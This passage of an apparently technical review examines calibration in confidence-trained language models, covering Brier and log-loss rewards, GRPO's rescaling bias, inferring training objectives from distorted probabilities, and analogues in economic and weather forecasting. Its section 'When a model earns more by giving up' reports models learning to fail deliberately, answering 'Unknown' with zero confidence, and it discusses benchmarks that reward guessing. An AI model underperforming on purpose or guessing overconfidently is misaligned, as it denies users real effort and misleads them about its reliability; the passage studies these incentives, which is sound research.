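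The Brier penalty on its own would not do this. Its expected value is −η(1 − η) for a model whose stated confidence equals its chance of success, η, so it is zero whether success or failure is certain. A model could therefore avoid the penalty by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating a confidence of zero. The bonus for correctness has to outweigh this incentive.

Damani and colleagues prove how large the bonus for a right answer must be. If the model's chance of success rises slightly, some wrong answers become right. Each of these earns the bonus, but now receives the penalty for a right answer instead of the penalty for a wrong one. The small adjustment to c has almost no effect, because c was already at its best value. So the bonus must be at least as large as the penalty for a right answer minus the penalty for a wrong one, at every c. For the Brier penalty this difference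 is (1 − c)² − c² = 1 − 2c, which never exceeds 1. For log loss it is log((1 − c)/c), which grows without limit as c approaches zero, so no fixed bonus is enough.

The table compares the methods on the questions used for training and on six other tests. The separate classifier is a second language model that learned to predict whether the first model's answers were correct.

| Training | Accuracy | ECE | Accuracy, other tests | ECE, other tests |
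|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness only, with separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Correctness and Brier | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The Brier penalty nearly eliminated the expected calibration error (ECE) on familiar questions and lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. On maths problems, it cut the ECE from 0.26 to 0.10 with almost no change in accuracy. On the other tests, the ECE was 0.21, which is still large. When the model gave several incompatible answers to the same question, its confidences in them added up to about 1 on the training task but to more than 1 elsewhere.

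Most of the improvement came from the reward, although the model trained with the Brier penalty also wrote an analysis of its own uncertainty before stating a number. When Damani and colleagues asked the correctness-only model to write the same analysis, its ECE fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. Leaving the analysis out of the Brier-trained model's responses raised its ECE from 0.03 to 0.09.

### When a model earns more by giving up

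Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, let the rewards for right and wrong answers be any two smooth functions of the stated confidence, f(c) and g(c). The expected reward is then

ηf(c) + (1 − η)g(c)

They look for pairs of functions that make it best to state c = η and that never make an honest model worse off for having a better chance of success. A pair does both if and only if it meets three conditions:

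- There is a function w(c) such that f rises with slope (1 − c)w(c) and g falls with slope c × w(c).
- w(c) is never negative.
- As c approaches zero, f(c) is at least as large as g(c).

The first two conditions give the expected reward a slope of (η − c)w(c). Apart from the sign, this is the general formula for proper losses, with the same weight w. If w is positive everywhere, the expected reward rises until c reaches η and falls afterwards, so η is the only number that maximizes it. If w is zero everywhere, as it is for the correctness reward, every number gives the same expected reward.

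The third condition ensures that an honest model can't increase its expected reward by giving up. As its chance of success η increases, its expected reward changes at the rate f(η) − g(η). Since f rises and g falls with the stated confidence c, this rate is never negative if f(0) is at least g(0). The correctness reward with one Brier penalty only just meets this condition, because f(0) and g(0) are both 0.

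Doubling the Brier penalty breaks the third condition. A right answer now earns 1 − 2(1 − c)² and a wrong one −2c², so at zero confidence they earn −1 and 0. The best number is still η, but the expected reward for an honest attempt is η − 2η(1 − η). At a 0.3 chance of success this is

0.3 − 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = −0.12

A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0, so the model does better by not trying. The table shows the expected reward for an honest attempt under four schemes, all of which give 0 for deliberate failure.

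| Reward | η = 0.1 | η = 0.3 | η = 0.5 | η = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier penalty alone | −0.09 | −0.21 | −0.25 | −0.16 |
| Correctness, one Brier penalty | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.64 |
| Correctness, double Brier penalty | −0.08 | −0.12 | 0 | 0.48 |
| Correctness, log loss | −0.23 | −0.31 | −0.19 | 0.30 |

With the doubled penalty, giving up pays whenever the chance of success is below one half. With log loss, it pays below about 0.65. Hard questions should suffer most, and they did when Tan and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 3B on a version of the two-paragraph questions. These are its accuracies by difficulty:

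| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness, one Brier penalty | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness, double Brier penalty | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness, log loss | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |

The doubled penalty reduced the model's correct answers by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones. By the end of training, models trained with such rewards sometimes answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. With a Brier penalty or log loss alone, accuracy was close to zero on every dataset.

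The incentive did not always have this effect. On one set of maths problems, the doubled penalty left accuracy on hard questions at 32%, although the model would have received a higher reward by giving up on most of them. On another set, accuracy fell to almost zero at every difficulty level. One possible reason accuracy did not fall on the first set is that reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that the model already produces. If a model never fails deliberately while stating very low confidence, training can't reinforce that combination.

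Log loss is safe if its weight is small enough. When Tan and colleagues multiplied it by about 0.19, giving up increased the expected reward only when the chance of success was very low, and accuracy stayed close to what the correctness reward produced.

### Penalties for wrong answers

A model can also express doubt by declining to answer. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) reviewed popular tests of language models and confirmed that most give "I don't know" no more credit than a wrong answer, which rewards guessing. Developers choose methods and models by these scores, so the incentive to guess affects training even if no individual training reward includes it. On one factual test, OpenAI's o4-mini has slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, although it gets more than three quarters of the questions wrong. GPT-5-mini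 makes far fewer errors because it often declines to answer.

They propose a penalty for wrong answers, stated in the question itself. If a right answer earns 1, a wrong one costs t/(1 − t) and declining earns 0, an attempt is worth

η − (1 − η) × t/(1 − t)

The expected score for answering is positive exactly when η, the probability that the answer is right, is above t. For t = 0.75 the penalty for a wrong answer is 3, so a model should answer only if it is more than 75% likely to be right. Under this rule, the model decides whether to answer instead of stating its confidence as a number, and the person who sets the test can choose t to match how serious an error would be.

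Kalai and colleagues tried this on 4,326 factual questions with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The models declined more often when the prompt stated a higher threshold, but not often enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four had negative scores and would have done better by declining every question. A negative score means that fewer than 75% of the attempted answers were right at a penalty of 3, and fewer than 90% at a penalty of 9, although the instructions made answering worthwhile only above those levels. This reveals overconfidence without asking the models to state their confidence as a number.

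The scoring rule also changed which method looked better. Kalai and colleagues had each model answer twice and decline if its answers disagreed. Under ordinary scoring, this reduced both errors and accuracy, so a developer who ranked methods by accuracy would reject it. When the penalties were stated, the method improved every model's score.

The threshold rule leads back to rewards for stated confidence. Imagine putting the same question to a model at every threshold from 0 to 1. A model that states c = 0.7 is in effect willing to answer at all thresholds below 0.7 and declines at the rest. If v(t) is the weight given to threshold t, the total scores are

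f(c) = ∫₀ᶜ v(t) dt

g(c) = −∫₀ᶜ v(t) × t/(1 − t) dt

Tan and colleagues prove that every reward meeting their three conditions has this form, apart from constants added to f and g. The weight v(t) = 2(1 − t), which emphasises low thresholds, gives a reward of 1 − (1 − c)² for a right answer and −c² for a wrong one. Damani and colleagues use this reward. Weighting all thresholds equally gives c for a right answer and c + log(1 − c) for a wrong one. Tan and colleagues call this reward the Brier-log hybrid.

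### Rewards that lean towards one error

All these rewards are highest at c = η, but they differ in how much reward a model loses when c is too high or too low. As with proper losses, an error in one direction can reduce the reward more than an equal error in the other. Tan and colleagues order their rewards from those that tend to produce overconfidence to those that tend to produce underconfidence. They add two adjustable families, called Overconfidence-k and Underconfidence-k, on either side of the Brier reward. The table shows how much expected reward a model loses when its confidence is off by 0.2 and its true chance of success is 0.7.

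| Reward | Weight w(c) | Cost of stating 0.9 | Cost of stating 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | zero | 0 | 0 |
| Overconfidence-4 | falls as c rises | 0.018 | 0.024 |
| Correctness, one Brier penalty | constant | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| Underconfidence-4 | rises with c | 0.081 | 0.049 |
| Brier-log hybrid | rises more steeply | 0.130 | 0.047 |

The correctness reward has no lean of its own. It comes first because Overconfidence-k approaches it as k grows.

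Tan and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 3B, Qwen 3 4B and Gemma 4 E2B with these rewards and measured accuracy minus average stated confidence. In all three models, overconfidence tended to shrink with each reward down the list. It was greatest with the correctness reward and slightly lower with Overconfidence-1000. On one set of maths problems, the Brier reward and the hybrid both produced well-calibrated models. The exception was Qwen 3 4B on the DeepMath-103K dataset. Tan and colleagues attribute this to the model's many responses in the wrong format, which lowered its accuracy.

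The lean may not be the only reason for this pattern. The penalty for overconfidence also rises steadily down the table, from 0 to 0.130. Models usually begin training overconfident, so a reward near the top may correct them too weakly. Starting from an underconfident model would help separate the two explanations, because the penalty for stating 0.5 when the chance is 0.7 is almost the same for the last three rewards.

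The conditions also don't guarantee that training will preserve accuracy. The hybrid meets all three, yet it reduced the accuracy of Qwen 2.5 3B on the easy questions of DeepMath-103K from 53% to 33%. An honest attempt with a 0.5 chance of success earns only 0.15 under the hybrid, compared with 0.25 under the Brier reward, so the model has less incentive to solve difficult problems.

### Training the number separately

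Ma and colleagues argue that one reward should not train both the answer and the stated confidence. In their comparison on Qwen3-8B, the Brier reward cut the average ECE of stated confidence from 0.372 to 0.139. But accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, was 32.8% after training with the Brier reward and 40.0% after ordinary GRPO. The competition has only 30 problems, so the gap is about two problems. Averaged over all five tests, the difference in accuracy was less than one percentage point.

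Their explanation is that the two goals conflict during training. Suppose a model is overconfident, but its more confident responses are still right more often than the others. Training can lower its average confidence by making those responses rarer, which also makes right answers rarer. Damani and colleagues prove that the goals don't conflict at the optimum, but a model may lose accuracy before reaching it.

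The remedy, called DCPO, applies the correctness reward only to the reasoning and the answer, and a second reward, −|c − target|, only to the stated confidence c. The target is the average of whether this answer was right (1 or 0) and the share of right answers in the group of attempts at the same question. DCPO reached an average accuracy of 60.8% and an ECE of 0.128, compared with 56.5% and 0.139 for the Brier reward. When Ma and colleagues removed the separation between the two rewards, the ECE doubled to 0.258 and accuracy fell to 57.3%.

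Tan and colleagues point out that the second reward is not proper. Suppose 80% of a large group of attempts are right and the model can't tell which. The target is (0.8 + 1)/2 = 0.9 after a right answer and (0.8 + 0)/2 = 0.4 after a wrong one. Stating the median target minimizes the average absolute error, so the best number to state is 0.9. In general, if a share η of the attempts are right, the best number is (1 + η)/2 when η is above one half, which overstates the chance of being right, and η/2 when η is below one half, which understates it.

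Using only the group's share of correct answers as the target would remove this distortion, but it raised the ECE to 0.209, so the distortion was evidently not the largest source of error in these experiments. The model may need feedback on individual answers to learn which of its attempts at a question are likely to be correct.

Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, also train the number separately, but they use supervised fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning. The model gives an answer, and the method reads off the probability s_i with which it would state each whole percentage i from 0 to 100. If y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the loss is

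Σ s_i × (y − i/100)²

The expected loss is linear in the probabilities s_i, so the optimum puts all the probability on one number, just as a correctness reward puts it all on one answer. Here the collapse is harmless because the number is the one closest to η. A model with a two-thirds chance of being right should always write 67%.

Li and colleagues trained three models on the two-paragraph questions and tested them on these questions and four other datasets. The average ECE fell from 0.277 to 0.108 for Llama 3.1 8B, from 0.439 to 0.188 for Ministral 8B, and from 0.378 to 0.287 for Qwen2.5 7B. The theory does not predict such different results, since the loss has the same optimum for every model.

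### Models that use only a few numbers

Models tend to state the same few confidence values, which limits what a calibration reward can achieve. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found this clustering before reinforcement learning began, and training with a calibration reward did not remove it. The reward lowered the ECE by shifting probability among these values, but it did not improve the AUROC, so stated confidence became better calibrated on average without becoming better at separating correct answers from incorrect ones.

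The clustering persists because reinforcement learning can reward a number only after the model has sampled it. If the model writes "95%" in 99 out of 100 responses, it will rarely sample the number that would have earned a higher reward. The loss that Li and colleagues use sums over every number, so it doesn't require sampling. But its gradient for each number is proportional to that number's current probability, so rare numbers still become more likely only slowly.

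The evidence on how much training helps is mixed. Damani and colleagues raised the AUROC from 0.54 to 0.69 on their training task, and Ma and colleagues describe the confidences under DCPO as balanced and continuous. But in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026), models trained with either method stated only a few confidence values on coding problems, and they gave the same values to right and wrong answers. The paper attributes this to expressing confidence as sampled text, and says that changing the reward cannot fix the problem.

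### How GRPO can undo a proper reward

Even a strictly proper reward can produce extreme overconfidence if the training algorithm rescales it. GRPO samples a group of responses to the same question and subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward. The original version then divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, show that this division causes the overconfidence when a model predicts the probability of an uncertain event.

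Suppose an event happens in 80 of 100 cases that the model cannot tell apart, and the reward is the log of the probability it gave to what happened. Three responses in a group state 0.78, 0.80 and 0.82. All three face the same outcome. For the response that states 0.82, the difference from the group's average reward is:

| | If the event happens | If it does not | Average over the 100 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
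| Before dividing | +0.025 | −0.102 | −0.0005 |
| After dividing | +1.22 | −1.24 | +0.73 |

Before the rewards are divided by their spread, stating a higher number loses about four times as much reward when the event fails to happen as it gains when the event happens. Successes are four times as common, so the gains and losses almost cancel, and this balance makes the reward proper. But the rewards in the group are also about four times as spread out when the event fails to happen, so dividing by the spread makes each gain and loss nearly equal. Because successes are more common, the training now favours the higher number.

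The same thing happens with any smooth proper reward once the numbers in a group lie close together. If they have standard deviation s, the spread of the rewards after each outcome is about s times the slope of the reward for that outcome. The division cancels the slope, so moving c upwards is worth 1/s when the event happens and −1/s when it does not. The average is

(2η − 1)/s

This is positive at every c if η is above one half, so the stated probability keeps rising until it reaches the maximum. The division turns a strictly proper reward into the equivalent of absolute loss. Bereket and Leskovec found a similar bias when they simulated a Brier reward, and they expected it for other strictly proper rewards.

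The first test used 10,000 artificial questions in 20 categories, each with its own randomly chosen probability. The model could state any whole percentage from 1 to 99. With ordinary GRPO, it learned to state 99% for every category above one half and 1% for every category below. The ECE was 0.239, almost exactly the 0.24 expected from such extreme reports when true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Without the division, the ECE was 0.002.

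In a second experiment, Qwen3-4B predicted whether suppressing a gene would strongly affect the activity of a group of other genes, with real laboratory results as the outcomes:

| Training | ECE, artificial questions | ECE, gene experiments | Accuracy, gene experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.292 | 67% |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.036 | 68% |

Accuracy barely changed, so a developer who monitored only accuracy would have missed the problem. Models trained with PPO and RLOO, two other algorithms that do not divide by the spread, were also well calibrated.

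The effect should be weaker when a model states confidence in its own answers. A group then often contains both right and wrong answers, and the same division applies to all of them, so their relative weight does not change. The bias returns on questions where the responses in a group are all right or all wrong. Damani and colleagues removed the division from GRPO, and Tan and colleagues also trained without it.

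## Can the objective be inferred from the pattern of distortion?

The table below gives the best reports under each loss and reward from the earlier sections when there are two labels. Someone who knew the true probabilities and saw only a model's reports could try to use the table to infer the objective from the pattern of distortion.

| Objective | η = 0.2 | η = 0.8 | η = 0.99 | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
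| Log loss, Brier score | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.99 | no distortion |
| Cubed error | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.91 | squeeze (halves the log-odds) |
| Focal loss, γ = 2 | 0.37 | 0.63 | 0.85 | squeeze (divides them by about 2.7) |
| Label smoothing, α = 0.1 | 0.23 | 0.77 | 0.941 | ceiling at 0.95, floor at 0.05 |
| Entropy penalty, λ = 0.1 | 0.22 | 0.78 | 0.983 | slight squeeze, ceiling at 0.99995 |
| Generalised cross-entropy (GCE), κ = 0.5 | 0.06 | 0.94 | 0.9999 | stretch (doubles the log-odds) |
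| Correctness reward, β = 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.9999 | stretch that varies with η |
| Class weight, w = 3 | 0.43 | 0.92 | 0.997 | shift (adds 1.10 to the log-odds) |
| Absolute loss, correctness reward alone | 0 | 1 | 1 | step at one half |
| Hinge loss (a score, not a probability) | −1 | 1 | 1 | step at one half |

A squeeze pulls reports towards one half, and a stretch pushes them towards 0 and 1. A shift moves every report towards the same label. Class weighting does this, so its row is the only row of probabilities in which the reports for η = 0.2 and η = 0.8 do not add up to 1. A ceiling stops reports from passing a fixed value, however certain the case is. With a step, the report depends only on whether η is above one half.

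One point on the curve reveals very little about the objective. A report of 0.63 at η = 0.8 fits the focal loss with γ = 2, a temperature of 2.7, or label smoothing with α = 0.58. At η = 0.99, this label smoothing would give 0.71, while the other two would both give 0.85.

### What a perfect match leaves open

Suppose an observer knows the whole distortion map exactly. For a differentiable two-label loss, the slope of the expected loss can take the same form as for the margin losses:

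dL/dq = (r(q) − η) × D(q)

where D is positive. The best report is the q at which r(q) = η, so the map reveals r but says nothing about D. Replacing D with any other positive function gives a different loss with the same best reports. For example, squared error applied to the corrected output p̂(q) of the focal calibration map is lowest at the same reports as the focal loss.

Lieli, Stinchcombe and Grolmusz (2019), in *Unrestricted and controlled identification of loss functions*, trace this construction to Osband's principle. They apply it to forecasts of quantities, where the mean is the best forecast under every loss in a large family called Bregman losses. The mean of an outcome coded 0 or 1 is η, so all these losses have the identity map. Accurate probabilities therefore don't reveal which strictly proper loss a developer used.

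Forcing the forecaster to answer 0 or 1 can distinguish between these losses. Lieli and colleagues take a Bregman family with one adjustable setting and derive the probability above which a forecaster should answer 1. This cut-off is 0.58 when the setting is 1 and 0.81 when it is 5. Both forecasters would report 0.8 for the hundred scans if they could give a probability, but if they had to choose a label, the first would say "disease" and the second "healthy".

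This works for people, who can weigh the penalties again when the permitted answers change. Training fixes how a network responds, so the restriction would have to be in place during training.

The ambiguity is limited. Lieli and colleagues prove that, among smooth convex losses, those that share a given loss's best forecasts form a vanishingly small set in a precise mathematical sense. Almost any other loss in that class would produce a different best forecast in at least one case. But the set still contains infinitely many losses, and some of them penalise errors very differently.

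### Other causes of the same shapes

The table also doesn't show that some objectives produce identical distortions. Cubed error, log loss followed by a temperature of 2, and exponential loss with its scores passed through the ordinary sigmoid all halve the log-odds. Label smoothing has the same effect as random label noise, and a class weight has the same effect as resampling or a higher disease rate in the training data.

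Other pairs produce distortions that differ by too little to matter. Komisarenko and Kull found that, with two labels, the focal calibration map is within 0.001 of the map for a temperature change. With more than two labels, focal loss can be distinguished from a temperature change, but GCE still cannot, because the two match exactly.

Distortion can also come from causes other than the objective. Overfitting looks like a stretch of the log-odds. Sampling settings matter when an observer estimates a language model's answer probabilities from repeated answers. Sampling at a temperature of 0.5 doubles the log-odds, just as GCE with κ = 0.5 does. Top-p sampling keeps only the likeliest options up to a chosen total probability. With a limit of 0.9 and two one-token answers, both can appear if the model gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, but only the first appears if it gives them 0.95 and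 0.05. The likelier answer's observed frequency therefore matches the model's probability up to 0.9 and then jumps to 1.

Recalibration can remove the distortion that might reveal the objective. If a developer trains a model with GCE at κ = 0.5, reaches the minimiser and then applies a temperature of 2, the model outputs the true probabilities.

Even a correct inference may not match the reward the developer wrote. In Bereket and Leskovec's experiment with ordinary GRPO, an observer would infer a step-shaped distortion and conclude that the reward resembled absolute loss. The reward in the code was strictly proper, but the observer's conclusion would correctly describe what training encouraged after GRPO's rescaling. At best, the pattern identifies a class of effective objectives.

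### A test between smoothing and temperature

Enough labelled cases can distinguish some explanations. Suppose a model assigns 0.77 to cases whose true probability is 0.8. Either label smoothing with α = 0.1 or a temperature of 1.147 would produce this. The temperature divides the log-odds of 1.386 by 1.147 to give 1.208, which corresponds to a probability of 0.77.

The two explanations disagree about more confident reports. For a report of 0.941, they imply:

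- Smoothing: η = (0.941 − 0.05)/0.9 = 0.99
- Temperature: log-odds of 2.769 × 1.147 = 3.177, so η = 0.96

An evaluator can collect labelled cases with reports near 0.941 and count the errors. To reject the temperature explanation with a 5% one-sided test, and to have a 90% chance of doing so if smoothing is the true cause, the usual normal approximation requires

n = [(1.645 × √(0.96 × 0.04) + 1.282 × √(0.99 × 0.01)) / 0.03]² ≈ 225

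Among 225 cases, the temperature explanation predicts 9 errors and the smoothing explanation predicts about 2. If the evaluator rejects temperature when there are 4 errors or fewer, the chance of rejecting it is 5.2% when temperature is the true explanation and 92% when smoothing is.

All 225 cases need reports close to 0.941. If only 2% of the model's reports are in that range, the evaluator has to label or screen more than 11,000 cases. The calculation also assumes the match at 0.77, and measuring the true probability there to within two percentage points takes about 1,500 more labelled cases. The focal loss is far harder to distinguish from a temperature change, because detecting a gap of 0.001 near η = 0.8 would take about 1.4 million cases under the same requirements.

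A ceiling on the model's reports can be detected without labels. An exact minimiser of the smoothed loss never gives a report above 0.95, whereas the model with the changed temperature gives one whenever η exceeds 0.967. If the test set contains many easy cases and the reports for them all stop just short of 0.95, smoothing is the better explanation. But a later change of temperature would move the ceiling. For example, T = 0.5 would raise it to 0.997, where it is much harder to notice.

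### Estimating the costs behind economic forecasts

Economists have studied this inverse problem for forecasts of quantities such as growth and budget deficits. The loss in this case is the cost that a forecaster attaches to different errors, which nobody else can see. Elliott, Komunjer and Timmermann (2002), in *Estimating Loss Function Parameters*, assume that the cost depends on the error e, the outcome minus the forecast, in this way:

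cost = a × |e|^p if the outcome is above the forecast

cost = (1 − a) × |e|^p if it is below

The asymmetry a lies between 0 and 1, and a = 0.5 means that the loss penalizes both kinds of error equally. The researcher chooses p and estimates a.

When p = 1, raising the forecast slightly reduces the loss in proportion to a for each outcome above it and increases the loss in proportion to 1 − a for each outcome below it. These changes balance when the share of outcomes below the forecast is a. If outcomes fell below the forecast in 5 of 20 years, the simplest estimate of a is 0.25. When p = 2, the corresponding estimate is the total size of the errors for outcomes below the forecast divided by the total size of all errors.

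Elliott and colleagues applied this to budget forecasts by the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), with about 20 years of data per country. In the IMF's current-year forecasts for Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, the deficit was smaller than predicted in 15 or 17 years out of 20. The estimates of a were 0.25 or lower. Taken at face value, these estimates imply that the IMF treated a deficit above its forecast as at least three times as bad as one equally far below.

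The IMF may simply have been wrong, rather than guided by an asymmetric loss, since a forecaster with a pessimistic model and a symmetric loss would produce the same errors. In classifier terms, the estimate attributes all of the average error to the loss and none to imperfect optimisation.

Elliott and colleagues offer a partial check. If forecasts are optimal for some value of a, nothing the forecaster already knew should predict the errors after adjusting for that asymmetry. Each known fact, such as last year's error or last year's deficit, adds a condition, and one value of a must satisfy them all. The test rejects when no value does. A rejection means that the forecasts were not optimal or that the assumed family of losses was wrong, but it doesn't show which.

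With p = 1, they rejected optimality at the 5% level in 36 tests when they fixed a at 0.5, and in 7 when they estimated it. With p = 2, the counts were 40 and 7. Part of the drop is automatic, because one of their four sets of conditions contained only a constant, and some value of a always satisfies a single condition. Twenty observations also give a test little power. The journal version, *Estimation and testing of forecast rationality under flexible loss* (2005), likewise concludes that allowing for asymmetry can change whether forecasts are judged rational.

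Lieli and colleagues object to reading costs from a at all. With p = 1, the best forecast is a quantile, the value that a given share of outcomes falls below. Relabelling the scale with any increasing function leaves the quantile where it was, so a loss that measures errors on the relabelled scale has the same best forecast. Take a = 0.25 and an outcome of 0:

| Scale for measuring errors | Cost of a forecast 1 too high | Cost of a forecast 1 too low |
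|---|---|---|
| Original units, y | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Relabelled as −e^(−2y) | 0.65 | 1.60 |

Every year, a forecaster would publish the same numbers under either loss. On the original scale, the high forecast is penalized three times as heavily as the low one, while on the relabelled scale the low forecast is penalized about two and a half times as heavily as the high one. The estimate of *a* therefore supports a claim about the relative penalties only if there are independent grounds for the assumed scale.

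### Professional forecasters in the United States

Lee and Wang (2025), in *Estimation and Testing of Forecast Rationality with Many Moments*, applied the method with p = 2 to the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a quarterly survey that began in 1968. They used the average forecast for the next quarter, up to the end of 2019. The last column shows the result of testing whether any value of a makes the forecasts optimal, and a value below 0.05 counts as a rejection.

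| Growth in | a, all candidate facts | a, selected facts | p-value, selected facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| National output | 0.46 | 0.53 | 0.85 |
| Prices | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| Consumption | 0.37 | 0.23 | 0.04 |
| Residential investment | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.67 |

The result depends heavily on which facts the researcher assumes the forecasters knew. For investment, forecasters appear to treat errors in either direction as about equally bad when the full list is used. With the selected list, they appear to treat growth below their forecast as almost twice as bad as growth above it. Lee and Wang favour the selected list because unsuitable facts bias the estimate. In one simulation with a true value of 0.5, using every candidate fact gave an average estimate of 0.27 from 200 observations and 0.30 from 2,000, so more data barely helped. Their selection method gave 0.50 in both cases.

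Consumption has the strongest apparent asymmetry, but it is also the only series for which the test rejects the hypothesis that some value of a makes the forecasts optimal. If no value does, the estimate of 0.23 is hard to interpret as describing anyone's loss function. Using the survey average is also a problem, because forecasters with different loss functions can each make optimal forecasts while the average of those forecasts is optimal for none of them.

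### When a loss can be recovered

Lieli and Stinchcombe (2012), in *On the Recoverability of Forecasters' Preferences*, ask how much anyone could learn under ideal conditions, with a perfectly rational forecaster and an observer who knows every true probability. If the forecaster can answer only "disease" or "healthy", the observer can learn one number, the cut-off

c = cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a missed case)

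Even this requires cases close to the cut-off. If a clinic answers "healthy" at η = 0.2 and "disease" at η = 0.8, and the observer sees no cases in between, c could be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8. A missed case could then count anywhere from a quarter as much as a false alarm to four times as much.

With three or more possible outcomes, two materially different losses can produce the same forecasts in every situation. In one of Lieli and Stinchcombe's examples, the outcomes are 1, 2 and 3. One loss treats 2 and 3 as twice as far apart as 1 and 2, while the other treats 1 and 2 as three times as far apart as 2 and 3. Both make the median the best forecast, so no amount of data can distinguish the two losses.

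They prove that such cases are rare. For nearly all continuous losses that have a unique best forecast when the outcome is certain, an observer can in principle infer the loss from forecasts, except for its overall scale and any part that the forecast does not affect. This requires what they call "a tremendous amount of variation". The observer may need to see forecasts for nearly every possible distribution of outcomes, including those in which some outcomes are impossible.

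Assuming a family of losses makes the task much easier. If the family has one unknown parameter, one informative distribution is usually enough to infer it. For example, an observer who knew that a model minimised the focal loss could infer γ = 2 from one accurate point, such as a confidence of 0.63 at η = 0.8. But the same calculation still produces a value of γ if the model minimised a different loss.

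A forecaster often knows things that the observer doesn't. Lieli and Stinchcombe show that yes-or-no forecasts still put limits on the cut-off. Suppose a clinic uses private test results. Among patients who look alike to an outsider, 50% have the disease and the clinic answers "disease" for 80%. Each of those patients had a probability of at least c, so 0.8 × c cannot exceed 0.5, and c is at most 0.625. In another group, 60% have the disease and the clinic answers "disease" for only 30%. The other 70% all had probabilities below c, so

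0.6 ≤ 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × c

and c is at least 0.43. Together, the two groups imply that a missed case costs between 0.6 and 1.3 times as much as a false alarm. This assumes that the clinic judges its probabilities correctly, which the observer cannot check from the answers alone.

### Rain forecasts and editing software

Rain forecasts show how a plausible inference about motives can be wrong. Bickel and Kim (2008), in *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts*, compared 169,163 forecasts for 42 US locations with recorded rain. When The Weather Channel gave a 20% chance of rain for the same day, it rained 5.5% of the time.

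The company's exaggerated chances of rain do not fit a constant class weight. If it exaggerated because viewers resent unexpected rain more than an unexpectedly dry day, its reports would show the class-weight pattern in the table of shapes. Turning 5.5% into 20% takes a weight of 4.3, and the same weight would turn a true probability of 19% into a report of 50%. But same-day reports from 40% to 90% were well calibrated.

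Bickel and Kim point to the forecasting procedure instead. The company's meteorologists changed a description, such as "partly cloudy" to "isolated thunder", rather than the probability itself. Software then made the smallest adjustment to the underlying numbers needed to match the new description. Any probability up to 29% counted as dry, so the software seems to have treated all these values as nearly equivalent.

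The long-range forecasts also had a gap at 50%. Among 16,815 forecasts made eight days ahead, only 95 gave a 50% chance of rain, while 4,082 gave 60%. The gap came from the computer guidance, because people rarely edited forecasts more than six days ahead. A company that wanted to avoid sounding undecided might have produced the same pattern.

*Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers* (Bickel, Floehr and Kim, 2011) confirmed the earlier results in a study of almost 13 million forecasts from three providers. It also contains a simpler example of an apparent distortion that doesn't come from the forecaster's objective. The National Weather Service usually left its public forecast blank when the chance of rain was 10%, and Bickel and colleagues counted a blank as zero. Counting blanks this way would be enough to make the service appear to underestimate the chance of rain.

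### Reports designed to persuade

Sometimes a forecaster has a motive to distort its reports, and theory can predict the shape of the distortion. *Persuasive Calibration* (Feng and Tang, 2025) studies a forecaster who gains from influencing a decision-maker. The decision-maker takes each report at face value, and the forecaster must keep the ECE within a fixed limit.

Suppose a company earns a fee for every patient a hospital treats, and the hospital treats patients with a reported risk of at least 0.75. Half the patients have a true risk of 0.9 and the other half have a true risk of 0.3. If the reported risks equal the true risks, the hospital treats 50% of the patients.

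The company can do better without any calibration error. It reports 0.75 for all the high-risk patients and a third of the low-risk ones. These patients' average risk is (0.9 + 0.3/3)/(1 + 1/3) = 0.75, so the reports are perfectly calibrated, and the hospital now treats 67% of patients. If an ECE of 0.03 is allowed, the company can add more low-risk patients until the group's average risk falls to 0.71, and the hospital then treats 73%. A reliability diagram would reveal only the increase from 67% to 73%.

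Feng and Tang derive the general pattern for a forecaster whose gain depends only on the report. Within the permitted error, the forecaster gains most by overstating high probabilities, understating low ones, and reporting accurately in the middle. Any of these three ranges can be empty, as the bottom one is for the company. GCE distorts both ends in the same directions, but it also distorts the middle.

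They note that neural networks often show similar overconfidence and suggest that treating the training loss as the persuader's gain could explain it. This seems unlikely for the image classifiers they cite, from Guo and colleagues. Those networks were trained with log loss, under which exaggerating confidence does not reduce the expected loss on new cases, and overfitting already explains the pattern. The resemblance is better evidence that one cannot use a reliability diagram to tell a persuader from an overfitted model.

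### Recovering the reward of a language model

A brief literature search found no published attempt to infer a classifier's training loss from its reported probabilities, although such work may exist. The nearest research uses inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from behaviour, to recover the rewards that language models were trained on. *Insights from the Inverse* (2024) extracted reward models from language models trained with RLHF. The extracted rewards approximated the original ones and often did at least as well at reducing toxic output. The paper lists as one of the main difficulties that more than one reward can explain the same behaviour.

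The formula for reward training with a penalty for leaving the reference model shows where part of that difficulty comes from. At the optimum, two answers with model probabilities q₁ and q₂, and reference probabilities p₁ and p₂, satisfy

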